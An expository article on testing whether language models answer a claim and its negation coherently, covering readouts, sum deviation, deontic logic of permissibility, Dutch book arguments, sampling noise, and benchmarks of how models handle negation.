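# Negation and complement coherence in language models' judgments of truth and permissibility

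## What a negation test asks of a model

In a negation test, researchers ask a language model about a claim and, separately, about the denial of that claim. These two questions form a negation pair. The test measures coherence, which is whether the answers are consistent with each other, regardless of whether any of them is correct. Researchers have run such tests on facts, forecasts, legal clauses and moral dilemmas.

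Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to override a patient's refusal of treatment. One user describes the case to a model and asks whether overriding the refusal is permissible. In a new conversation, where the model can't see the first, another user gives the same description and asks whether overriding it is impermissible. If the model may reply only "yes" or "no", the two answers can combine in four ways.

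| "Is it permissible?" | "Is it impermissible?" | What the two answers amount to |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The hospital may override the refusal |
| no | yes | The hospital may not override it |
| yes | yes | It may and it may not |
| no | no | Neither holds |

A model that answers yes/no or no/yes gives a single consistent verdict, though half the hospital's ethics committee may disagree with it. The yes/yes and no/no patterns need explaining. "Permissible" and "impermissible" are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true, so a model that gives same-side answers ("yes" to both questions, or "no" to both) has answered one question incorrectly.

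The hospital case comes from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which uses it to introduce an audit of 16 models on 14 other dilemmas. Elkins and Chun hold that a verdict on an act should stay the same when the question is negated. Their pairs use "should" and "should not", which makes the rule a little looser, because someone who thinks an act is optional can reject both statements.

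### Why the test needs no answer key

A negation test can detect errors without a list of right answers, because the right answers to a question and its negation must differ. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. A tester finds inputs whose relation a person can verify, works out how the true answers must then be related, and looks for cases where the model's answers break that relation. In a negation pair, one question denies what the other affirms, so if the model gives the same answer to both, at least one answer is wrong, though the test does not show which. Software engineers have long used the same idea, called metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output nobody can look up.

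Fluri and colleagues chose three settings where correct answers are unavailable for different reasons. Some chess engines play better than any human who might grade their moves. Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. Nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will reoffend once a judge has jailed the suspect. Moral questions are even harder to check, because no later event settles them and informed people continue to disagree.

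Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists even where it is unknown, which some philosophers deny of morality. The negation test does not depend heavily on this assumption. A person who thinks moral verdicts express attitudes rather than report facts would still find it odd to judge an act permissible under one wording and wrong under another. Elkins and Chun picked dilemmas without obvious right answers so that a model's baseline answers would reflect moral uncertainty rather than factual error.

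A single same-side pair shows that a model has made a mistake, but even a long run of coherent pairs shows very little about the quality of its judgments. A model would pass the test if it called every act permissible, however cruel, and always denied that the act was impermissible. Imel and Qi (2026) point out in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* that a model reporting a probability of 0.5 for everything is also perfectly consistent, but gives its user no information.

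### Readouts

To compare two judgments, researchers first have to extract them from the model. They can do this in several ways, and the method they use is called the readout.

The simplest form of answer is a written "yes" or "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, told five models to answer questions about legal texts in one word, and 99.4% of replies to yes/no questions contained just that word. Such replies are easy to score unless the question is itself negative. After "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", a "yes" can mean that it was wrong or that it wasn't, depending on the language and the speaker. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, interpreted each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening word and once by reading the whole sentence. On average, the two interpretations conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions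 and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. A careful tester therefore asks "Is it true that this is not so?" rather than "Isn't this so?", because otherwise some of the apparent incoherence will come from the tester misreading the replies.

A second readout uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". A model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher can add up the probabilities for the various spellings of "yes", do the same for "no", and rescale the two totals so that they sum to one. This gives a graded answer from a single question. However, many companies disclose probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes. The most likely first token also may not match what the model goes on to write, since a reply can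 open with "My answer is" or turn into a refusal. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores badly misrepresented the written answers of the chat models of that time.

A researcher can also ask the model for a percentage, but the answers are coarse. Li, He and Li (2026, *Beyond Calibration*) asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B to state probabilities, and 70% of its 960 answers were either 0.95 or 0.05.

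Graded ratings avoid the words "yes" and "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had models separately rate how acceptable a course of action and its alternative were, on scales of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The model's stance on the dilemma is the difference between the two average ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1.

The remaining option is free text, where the model writes what it would do in its own words and a second model classifies the reply as one of two verdicts or as no clear commitment. The third category matters for moral questions because a forced "yes" or "no" doesn't allow "it depends". Using free text shifts the risk of error to the classification, though this risk looked small in Huang's study, where classifier models from two different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored.

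These choices change results. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight readouts on simulated political surveys. Switching from first-token probabilities to a forced choice among the listed options raised the match with real German voters in 2017 by 0.24 on an accuracy score from 0 to 1. The study measured agreement with human survey data, not coherence, but the choice of readout probably affects coherence too.

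### Repeated draws and separate conversations

Models normally pick each token by a weighted random draw, called sampling, so the same question can get "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values raise the chance of unlikely tokens.

A single same-side pair may therefore be due to chance, so researchers ask each question many times and treat the rate of "yes" answers as a probability. Elkins and Chun took 30 samples per wording at temperature 0.7, then repeated part of the audit at temperature 0. The sensitivity to wording did not shrink, which suggests that random sampling did not cause it.

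Whether the two questions share a prompt matters as much as how often they are asked. In separate conversations, the model has no record of its earlier answer, so it cannot match it. In a single prompt, the earlier answer is part of the model's input, and the model can look coherent just by staying consistent with it. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven older models personality questionnaires both ways. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the prompt generally made a model's responses more alike across repeated runs, but also changed the responses. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) likewise found that LLaMA-3.1-Instruct sometimes answered an identical question differently depending on the preceding conversation. The effect is not universal. When Li and colleagues put ten related questions to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the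 average mismatch was the same whether they sent the questions together or one by one.

Separate conversations are the harder and more informative test. A defender of the model could reply that two separate requests are two separate contexts, and that the axioms of probability do not by themselves force the answers to agree. Imel and Qi grant this. But the way people use the answers does require agreement. Anyone who reads "yes, permissible" as the model's position on the hospital case assumes that the model would have taken the same position if the question had been negated.

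### The sum deviation

With probabilities in hand, the size of a mismatch is simple to compute. The sum deviation is the probability of "yes" to a claim, plus the probability of "yes" to its negation, minus one. For contradictories a coherent pair gives zero. If a model says "yes" to the claim at 0.7 and "yes" to the negation at 0.6, then

0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = +0.3.

A positive value means the model favors "yes" too much across the pair, and a negative value means it favors "no" too much. Li and colleagues use the same two numbers to show that this matters in practice, because someone who acted on both could accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

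The two answers can also be combined to roughly correct for the wording. A "yes" to the negation at 0.6 implies 0.4 for the claim, so the two wordings put the claim at 0.7 and 0.4. Their average is 0.55, and each differs from it by 0.15, half the sum's deviation from 1. Huang and colleagues split their moral data this way, treating the average as the judgment and the half-difference as bias from the wording. The split is reliable only to the extent that the wording shifts the two estimates by equal amounts in opposite directions.

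The sum deviation and the four answer patterns measure different things. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.35, the deviation is +0.3, but the answers are a consistent yes/no when 0.5 and above counts as "yes". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.52 deviate by only +0.07 but count as yes/yes.

Averages can also hide incoherence. Imel and Qi describe a model that answers each question with either 0.2 or 0.8 at random. Its average reports for a statement and its negation sum to exactly one, and so do half of its individual pairs. The other half sum to 0.6 above or below one, so the mean absolute deviation is 0.3. For this reason, studies usually report the mean absolute deviation alongside the signed average.

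Some measures, such as the one in *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), count a violation only when the two probabilities sum to more than one. This suits the paper's subject, whether a conclusion follows from given premises, because premises can leave both a conclusion and its denial unproved. In the hospital case, however, such a measure would miss every no/no. For example, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1 would not count as a violation, even though their sum deviation is −0.8.

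Changing the readout can reverse the sign of a model's mean sum deviation. Over 480 negation pairs, Li and colleagues found a mean of −0.264 for Qwen3.8-27B when they used first-token probabilities, with no/no in 196 pairs. When they asked the same model to state its probabilities, the mean was +0.054, and yes/yes was a more common fault than no/no. A claim that a model "leans toward no" is therefore incomplete without a stated readout.

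### Four possible causes

A same-side pair is a symptom, and at least four different faults can produce it.

The model may misread the negation. If it treats "impermissible" as "permissible", it answers the same question twice. It then says yes both times for acts it would allow and no both times for acts it would forbid, so its two probabilities sum to more than one in the first case and less than one in the second. One way to check for this is to remove the negative word. Imel and Qi built small worlds with exactly two outcomes and described both affirmatively, for example "the token is red" and "the token is blue". All three of the small models they tested still gave probabilities that did not sum to one, so trouble with "not" cannot fully explain the failure in those models.

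The model may instead favor a particular answer word. A bias toward "yes" produces "yes" to both questions whatever the act, and a bias toward "no" produces "no" to both. Huang points out that this bias is hard to isolate because, in a yes/no question, the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's printed position all change together. Separating them requires extra versions of the question that reverse the printed order or replace the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

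In a plain negation pair, a tendency to agree, which survey researchers call acquiescence, looks the same as a preference for the word "yes", since "yes" is how one agrees. Braun separated the two by asking both "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A respondent that tends to endorse the claim says "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, while one that favors the word "yes" says it both times. In English, most of Braun's five models did neither, shifting toward "no" under both wordings. Agreement bias also differs from sycophancy, which is siding with a view the user has expressed. A bare question gives the model little chance to do that.

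The sign of the deviation can make some explanations less likely without establishing which one is correct. The four small open-weight models in Elkins and Chun's audit had a pooled sum deviation of −0.54, meaning they seldom agreed with either "should" or "should not". That is strong evidence against a general tendency to agree. Elkins and Chun interpret the result as misread negation, which fits, but a bias toward the word "disagree" would produce the same result.

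Finally, the model may have no settled judgment to report. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers, which suggests the models had no firm view of the cases. A model that tossed a fair coin for each question would give same-side answers half the time, while its sum deviation would average zero over many draws. Real models seldom behave this way. Huang found that where a model's ratings showed a clear stance, its paired answers agreed and the bias nearly disappeared, while near the model's point of indifference the answers split widely and in a consistent direction. Indecision therefore often allows a pull toward a word to affect the answers, and a test made up only of easy cases could miss that pull entirely.

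## What logic and probability theory require of paired answers

A model must give different answers to two questions only if the questions are about contradictories. Many pairs of statements look like a claim and its denial but are related in some other way, and answering "yes" to both or "no" to both can then be good. A tester has to work out how two statements are related before counting a pair of answers as a mistake.

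### Contradictories, contraries and the scope of "not"

"Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" are contradictories, because exactly one is true. "Socrates is unwise" is only a contrary of "Socrates is wise", because the two can't both be true but would both be false if Socrates had middling judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives a similar example with general statements. The contradictory of "all pleasure is good" is "some pleasure is not good", while "no pleasure is good" is only a contrary, since some pleasures may be good and others bad.

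Two laws of logic explain the difference: non-contradiction, under which two opposed statements can't both be true, and excluded middle, under which at least one must be. Non-contradiction applies to both contraries and contradictories, but excluded middle applies only to contradictories, according to another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, on Aristotle's account of opposition. So answering "yes" to both statements is an error for either kind of pair, but answering "no" to both is an error only for contradictories.

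Testers can easily write a contrary by accident in English. Adjectives with negative prefixes, such as "unhappy", "unfair" and "unlikely", often allow a middle case where neither the adjective nor its opposite applies. A tester who pairs "Is rain likely?" with "Is rain unlikely?" should accept "no" to both when the chance of rain is about even. "Impermissible" is safer, because philosophers define it as "not permissible".

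The meaning of a denial also depends on which part of the sentence "not" applies to, which linguists call its scope. The scope is often unclear. "All the boys didn't leave" can mean that some boys stayed, which contradicts "all the boys left", or that every boy stayed, which is only a contrary of it. Similarly, "the hospital may not override the refusal" normally means that overriding is forbidden, but it can also mean that the hospital is free to leave the refusal alone. Only the usual meaning contradicts "the hospital may override the refusal". Putting the denial in front, as in "it is not the case that the hospital may override the refusal", removes the ambiguity, but the sentence sounds odd because natural languages almost never place negation there.

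Listeners also tend to interpret the denial of a claim as an assertion of its contrary. Someone who hears "I don't think it will rain" usually concludes that the speaker thinks it will stay dry, although the speaker might have no opinion. The listener assumes that the speaker has settled on one side. St. Anselm noticed the same thing about "ought" in the twelfth century. A Latin phrase that literally meant a man had no duty to marry sounded like an order to stay single. A researcher who records a model's "no" to "Should the hospital override the refusal?" as "the hospital should not" makes the same inference, and may attribute to the model a judgment it did not make.

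### When "no" to both is right

Some questions assume something false. "The king of France is bald" and "the king of France is not bald" look like contradictories, but France has no king. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that the negative sentence has two meanings. It can mean that France has a king who isn't bald, which is false, or that no bald man is king of France, which is true. If a model reads the negative sentence in the first sense, it is correct to answer "no" to both.

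Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson instead held that both sentences presuppose that there is a king, and that neither is true or false if there isn't one. On this account, a sentence can be not true without being false. Logicians who accept sentences without truth values therefore often use two kinds of "not". One keeps the presupposition, so the negated sentence also has no truth value when the presupposition fails, while the other cancels it, so the negated sentence is true whenever the original is false or has no truth value.

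"True" and "not true" are always contradictories, but "true" and "false" are contraries when a statement can be neither. For example, if a hospital never had an ethics committee, a careful model could answer "no" both when asked whether it is true that the committee has changed its mind and when asked whether it is false.

Vague words cause similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on negation reports that people often accept that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald. They may also accept that he is both bald and not bald, which makes it hard to use human practice as the standard. Some philosophers count statements about the future as another problem case. Aristotle discussed whether "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true or false today, and some readers have held that neither the statement nor its denial is true until the day comes.

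A tester can avoid most of these problems by stating the missing assumption in the question. In every question, Li and colleagues repeated a paragraph that defined three possible labels and said that exactly one applied. This left no good reason to reject both "the label is X" and "the label is not X".

### The complement rule

The same two laws are behind the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three basic axioms of probability:

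- No probability is below zero.
- A tautology, which is a statement true by its logical form alone, has probability 1.
- If two statements are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

A claim A and its denial are incompatible, so the third axiom gives

P(A or not-A) = P(A) + P(not-A).

"A or not-A" is a tautology, so the left side equals 1, and therefore

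P(A) + P(not-A) = 1.

A statement and its negation are incompatible by the law of non-contradiction, and their disjunction is a tautology by the law of excluded middle. Someone who rejects excluded middle for vague claims could let the two probabilities sum to less than one, but not more, with the remainder reflecting the chance that neither statement holds. Brian Weatherson has formulated probability axioms for intuitionistic logic, which does without excluded middle.

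If A and B are contraries, they can't both be true, so P(A) + P(B) is the probability that one of them is true, which is at most 1. The difference between 1 and this sum is the probability that neither is true.

Subcontraries are two statements that can both be true but can't both be false, such as "some pleasure is good" and "some pleasure is not good". Their denials can't both be true, so the probabilities of the denials sum to at most 1. The probabilities of the subcontraries therefore sum to at least 1, and the excess over 1 is the probability that both are true.

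### Permissible, required and forbidden

Deontic logic studies reasoning about what is required, permitted and forbidden. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, starts from the idea of an act being required and defines the other terms from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the definitions, which in plain words are as follows:

- An act is forbidden if not doing it is required.
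- An act is permissible if it is not forbidden.
- An act is optional if it is neither required nor forbidden.

The system also has an axiom that nobody is ever required both to do something and not to do it. Together with the definitions, this axiom puts every act into exactly one of three classes: required, optional or forbidden. The permissible acts are the required and optional ones.

The table applies this to the pairs that researchers might put to a model.

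| Pair | Relation | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | Sum of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permissible / impermissible | contradictories | error | error | exactly 1 |
| required / not required | contradictories | error | error | exactly 1 |
| required / forbidden | contraries | error | allowed | at most 1 |
| should / should not | contraries | error | allowed | at most 1 |
| approve / oppose | contraries | error | allowed | at most 1 |
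| permissible to do / permissible not to do | subcontraries | allowed | error | at least 1 |

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the hospital being required to override the refusal, 0.3 to it being forbidden to, and 0.5 to overriding being optional. Its probabilities for "required" and "forbidden" sum to 0.5. It should give 0.7 to "permissible to override" and 0.8 to "permissible not to override", which sum to 1.5. A tester who wrongly treated both pairs as contradictories would report deviations from 1 of −0.5 and +0.5, even though the model's probabilities are consistent.

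The "should" row, which covers Elkins and Chun's pairs, needs particular care because so many moral questions use that word. In ordinary use, "should" is weaker than "must", so a tester can't assume that it means "required". "You can skip the meeting, but you should attend" is sensible advice. If "should" meant "required", the sentence would contradict itself, because being permitted to skip the meeting means not being required to attend. A model that says "yes, you should attend" and also "yes, it is permissible not to attend" has therefore made no mistake.

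Answering "no" to both "required" and "forbidden" implies that an act is optional, but not that it is morally neutral. Volunteering for a dangerous rescue that others could carry out equally well is optional, yet few people would call it neutral. Researchers therefore need a separate question to measure approval in a model's answers.

### Disputed cases

Philosophers disagree about several of the assumptions behind the table. The best-known dispute concerns moral dilemmas. Suppose someone has promised Jones to meet him now and has promised Smith not to meet Jones. Both promises seem to create obligations, so the meeting seems both required and forbidden. The no-conflict axiom rules this out. Dropping that axiom isn't enough to allow dilemmas, because the other principles of the standard system imply that if two obligations conflict, everything is required. Logicians who accept dilemmas therefore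 also give up another principle, such as the principle that two separate obligations add up to an obligation to do both things.

If genuine dilemmas exist, answering "yes" to both "required" and "forbidden" can accurately describe one, and so can answering "no" to both "permissible to do" and "permissible not to do." The requirement to give opposite answers to "permissible" and "impermissible" is more secure, because the two are opposites by definition, whether or not the no-conflict axiom holds. Only a logic that changes the meaning of negation would put this requirement in doubt, and some conflict-tolerant logics do change it.

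Others reply that obligations conflict only before someone has weighed them. A lunch appointment creates an obligation, but the need to take a choking child to the hospital overrides it. On this view, standard deontic logic describes what is required all things considered. A tester can apply this view by adding "all things considered" to the question, although a philosopher who thinks that some dilemmas remain after weighing would still object.

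A second dispute is about gaps in the rules. Before legislators addressed whether a website could store its users' searches, the law arguably neither explicitly permitted nor explicitly forbade the practice. In standard deontic logic every act is required, optional or forbidden, so such a gap can't arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontic logic describes a way around this by adding the phrase "according to this system of rules". If the hospital's rulebook doesn't mention overriding refusals, a model can correctly deny both that the rulebook permits it and that the rulebook forbids it. The same two answers would contradict each other if the questions were about what is permissible outright.

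Georg Henrik von Wright, a philosopher who did much to found deontic logic, drew a related distinction between weak and strong permission in *The Analysis of Norms* (Gifford Archives). An act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden. It is strongly permitted if the authority's rules also cover it, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. Von Wright had earlier held that permission is just the absence of a prohibition, but he later rejected that view, partly because nobody can list every possible act in advance. For example, before someone discovered distillation, no lawgiver could have decided whether to allow people to get drunk on spirits.

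Prohibition is the contradictory of weak permission but only a contrary of strong permission, because an act that no rule covers is neither strongly permitted nor prohibited. A legal system can close this gap by adopting a rule that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Von Wright shows that the reverse rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, can't close it in general. If the system permits neither doing something nor refraining from it, the reverse rule would forbid both, and nobody could comply. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2024), in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, analyze both kinds of permission in input/output logic, a framework that treats norms as rules for deriving obligations from facts.

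A model could read "permissible" in either sense, and its choice may depend on the setting. In a question about a contract or a code of conduct, "permitted" easily suggests that some clause grants permission. In a question about ethics, the weak sense is more natural. A tester who wants exact contradictories can define the words in the prompt, or ask whether the act is forbidden and whether it is not forbidden.

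The philosophers who deny that moral statements are true or false might also ask how one such statement could contradict another. A common reply is to distinguish issuing a norm from reporting one. An official who says "You may park here for an hour" may be granting permission, but a passer-by who says it is describing an existing rule and can be wrong. A model that answers questions about a hospital's rules is also describing existing rules, so its answers can conflict as any two reports can.

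### The sure loss

The usual argument for obeying the complement rule is that anyone who bets on probabilities that break it can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose a trader treats a model's probabilities as fair prices. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, the trader will pay $0.70 for a bet that pays $1 if A is true. If the model also gives not-A a probability of 0.6, the trader will pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if A is false. A trader who buys both bets pays $1.30. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the trader gets back $1 and loses $0.30 whether or not A is true.

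| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on A, bought for $0.70 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| Bet on not-A, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If each bet pays $1, the loss in dollars equals the difference between one and the sum of the two probabilities. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, someone who gives 0.51 to both a statement and its denial pays $1.02 for a certain $1. When the probabilities sum to less than one, the bookmaker buys the bets instead of selling them. At prices of $0.30 and $0.40, the trader receives $0.70 and has to pay out $1.

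R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that if a set of prices obeys the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument against incoherent prices depends on this result, because it would be weak if coherent prices were equally exposed to guaranteed losses.

The Dutch book argument has well-known weaknesses. The loss happens only if someone places the bets and the outcome settles them, and a trader can always decline. The same incoherent prices also allow a sure gain, because a trader who sold both bets for $1.30 would pay out $1 and keep $0.30. Alan Hájek, who raised this second objection, showed how to repair the argument by assuming that people should accept favorable bets as well as fair ones. Even with this repair, a trader with incoherent prices may never lose money.

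Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency that the bets only reveal. Together the two bets guarantee $1, but the trader has valued them at $1.30. This interpretation suits moral questions better, since no event will ever settle a bet on whether overriding the refusal was permissible. The two prices are still inconsistent for anyone who accepts that the act is either permissible or not.

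### Sampling and noise

Random variation can make a coherent model look incoherent. For example, a model might answer "yes" to A in 60% of runs and "yes" to not-A in 40%. The two rates sum to one, so its sum deviation is zero. If a tester asks each question once, in separate conversations, the chance of "yes" to both is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the chance of "no" to both is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The model therefore gives the same answer to both questions in 48% of pairs, even though it has no overall bias toward "yes" or "no".

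More generally, if a coherent model says "yes" to A at rate p, single draws give same-side answers at a rate of 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9, and about 2% when p is 0.99. A high same-side rate from single draws may therefore show only that the model is undecided. Comparing the most common answer to each question over many runs mostly removes this problem. In the example, the most common answers are "yes" to A and "no" to not-A, which are consistent.

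Graded probabilities have a similar problem. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are coherent, but each reported number includes independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise in the sum of two reported numbers then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the mean absolute sum deviation is about 0.056. The signed mean is zero because positive and negative errors are equally likely.

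Repeated sampling also produces this kind of noise. With 30 runs per question, an estimated "yes" rate near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.09. This error alone produces a mean absolute sum deviation of roughly 0.10. Reducing that deviation to 0.056 takes nearly 100 runs per question.

The mean absolute deviation is also poor at revealing a small bias. Adding a constant bias of +0.05 to the noisy sum in the earlier example raises it only from 0.056 to 0.070. The signed mean rises from 0 to 0.05, which is much easier to notice over many pairs.

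Li and colleagues asked the commercial model Jev every question twice to estimate how much of the mismatch in its paired answers was noise. For each pair, they added the change in the answer to the claim and the change in the answer to its negation, then took the absolute value. A constant bias affects both rounds equally, so it cancels out and leaves only noise. They divided the result by √2 because the difference between two noisy readings varies more than a single reading. The average was 0.013, about a fifth of the observed mismatch, so noise explained little of it.

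### Why passing proves little

A consistently wrong model can pass a negation test as easily as the uninformative one that always answers 0.5. Replacing each probability p from a coherent model with 1 − p swaps the answers to a claim and its negation, so they still sum to one. No negation test can therefore distinguish the original model from the reversed model, even if the original is nearly always right.

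The table compares three models on a true claim and its negation. The last column gives the average squared gap between each probability and the correct value (1 for the claim and 0 for the negation), so lower is better.

| Model | Claim | Negation | Sum deviation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Consistently wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
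| Slightly incoherent | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.03 |

By far the most useful of the three models is the only one that fails the negation test, so Li and colleagues also checked accuracy. The label each system rated most probable matched the reference label for 63.8% of items with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen3.8-27B, so Jev had not become more coherent by giving less informative answers. This check needs an answer key, which moral questions don't have.

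A model can be coherent on negation pairs and still be incoherent on other questions. A model that always answers 0.5 passes every negation pair, but it also gives 0.5 to each of "overriding is required", "overriding is optional" and "overriding is forbidden". In standard deontic logic exactly one of these is true, so the three probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.5. A trader who paid $0.50 for a bet on each statement, with each bet returning $1 if its statement is true, would spend $1.50 and get back $1.

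Full coherence can also require more than good judgment does. The axioms give every tautology a probability of 1, however complicated. Someone who can't tell whether a long formula is a tautology or a contradiction might reasonably give both it and its negation a probability of 0.5. Those answers pass the negation test and fit the person's evidence, but still expose them to a sure loss.

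## Tests of whether models understand negation

A model that misreads "not" can give the same answer to a statement and its negation even when it has the facts right. Researchers check for this with questions that have known answers. If a model labels both "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" as true, the problem is how it handles negation. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) divides understanding negation into recognizing the negative expression and working out its scope.

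### Fill-in-the-blank probes

The early tests used models that could fill a gap in a sentence but could not follow instructions. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added a negation to each of a collection of factual sentences with one word missing, producing 42,867 negated sentences. They gave both versions to five models, including two sizes of BERT, a Google model trained to predict missing words.

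The larger BERT model completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot". Its most probable completion for a sentence about what Platonism is not named after was "Plato".

The overlap varied widely across models and topics. In the largest group of facts, the larger BERT model's first choice was the same for the original and negated statements in 45% of cases, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, an older model. BERT's overlap was only 0.3% for dates of birth, but this doesn't show comprehension, because the models often completed "not born in" with nonsense. The test also requires an answer for every blank, even though a negated statement usually has countless correct completions.

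### True-or-false tests and the effect of scale

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, had models label whole sentences as true or false. They generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and created false statements by substituting an unrelated word. The table shows an example of each main type and two models' accuracy on that type.

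| Example | Correct label | LLaMA-65B | Flan-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds | true | 96.3% | 86.1% |
| Bills are never part of birds | false | 3.1% | 96.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies | false | 1.3% | 94.6% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies | true | 99.3% | 6.2% |

LLaMA-65B, which was not trained to follow instructions, labeled almost everything true. Flan-T5-XXL, which was, did well on plain sentences but labeled nearly every negated sentence false. Testing only the bird sentences would not have revealed this problem, because "false" is the correct label for the negated one.

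García-Ferrero and colleagues also measured coherence. They counted a fact as coherent only if a model gave one label to all the affirmative sentences built from it and the opposite label to all the negative ones, up to 27 sentences in total. Flan-T5-XXL was coherent on 46.4% of the true facts but only 1.2% of those with a substituted word. Statements with "commonly" and "never" are contraries, so both can be false, as when something happens only occasionally. But for the chosen facts, one is true and the other false, so giving both the same label is still a mistake.

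Larger models did not reliably do better. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested several model families on six negation benchmarks. One benchmark used unfinished sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured the weight of known wrong endings, such as "painkiller", among the model's top guesses, so lower scores were better. Within the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model made the fewest of these errors. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) scored 0.083, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172.

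Training a model to follow instructions helped with some tasks but not others. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with this training, scored 0.195 on the unfinished sentences, worse than GPT-3. On one set of questions about whether a negated sentence follows from another, it scored 76.7%, compared with GPT-3's 52.5%. On another set it scored below chance, apparently because it treated "doesn't own a dog" as implying "doesn't own any animal". Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT had done well on hard examples in a small trial.

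*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why larger models can do worse on negated questions. Answering such a question takes both knowledge of the answer and an understanding of the negation. Knowledge grows steadily with scale, while understanding of negation stays low and then rises sharply.

Suppose a small model answers 60% of two-choice questions correctly and gives the same answers when "not" is added. It gets 40% of the negated questions right, because its original errors are now the correct answers. A larger model that answers 90% of the original questions correctly, and also doesn't change its answers, gets only 10% of the negated ones right. If that model begins to switch its answer in response to "not" 95% of the time, its score rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. Accuracy on negated questions can therefore fall and then recover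 as models grow. Zhang and colleagues found that the trend changed from falling to U-shaped to rising as they moved to stronger prompting methods or model families.

### Asking for something that is not the answer

Newer models still make errors of this kind. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, in a separate prompt, "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the second. The questions came from six datasets covering facts, logic puzzles and images. Each question had up to four negated versions, using "not", "never", "by no means" or a contraction such as "isn't".

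A misplaced "not" can change what a question is about, so the researchers used each dataset's structure and a grammar parser to find the relation being asked about and avoid negating a phrase that only identifies a person or thing. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each question was grammatical, unambiguous and a denial of the whole original proposition. It rejected 17% of 126,756 pairs, which left 105,048.

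Most of the rejections concerned scope, and 84% of the scope failures involved "never", which adds a claim about time. Three of the researchers checked 240 questions themselves. All three agreed about scope on 77% of them, so careful readers can disagree about what a negation covers even in short questions. Their majority verdict matched the model's on 85%.

The main measure was how often a model changed its answer when a question it had answered correctly was negated. Llama 3.1-8B repeated its original answer in 71% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Google's Gemma 3-27B did best, at 37%. When models changed their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. In the Gemma 3 family, the repeat rate fell as size increased, from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion.

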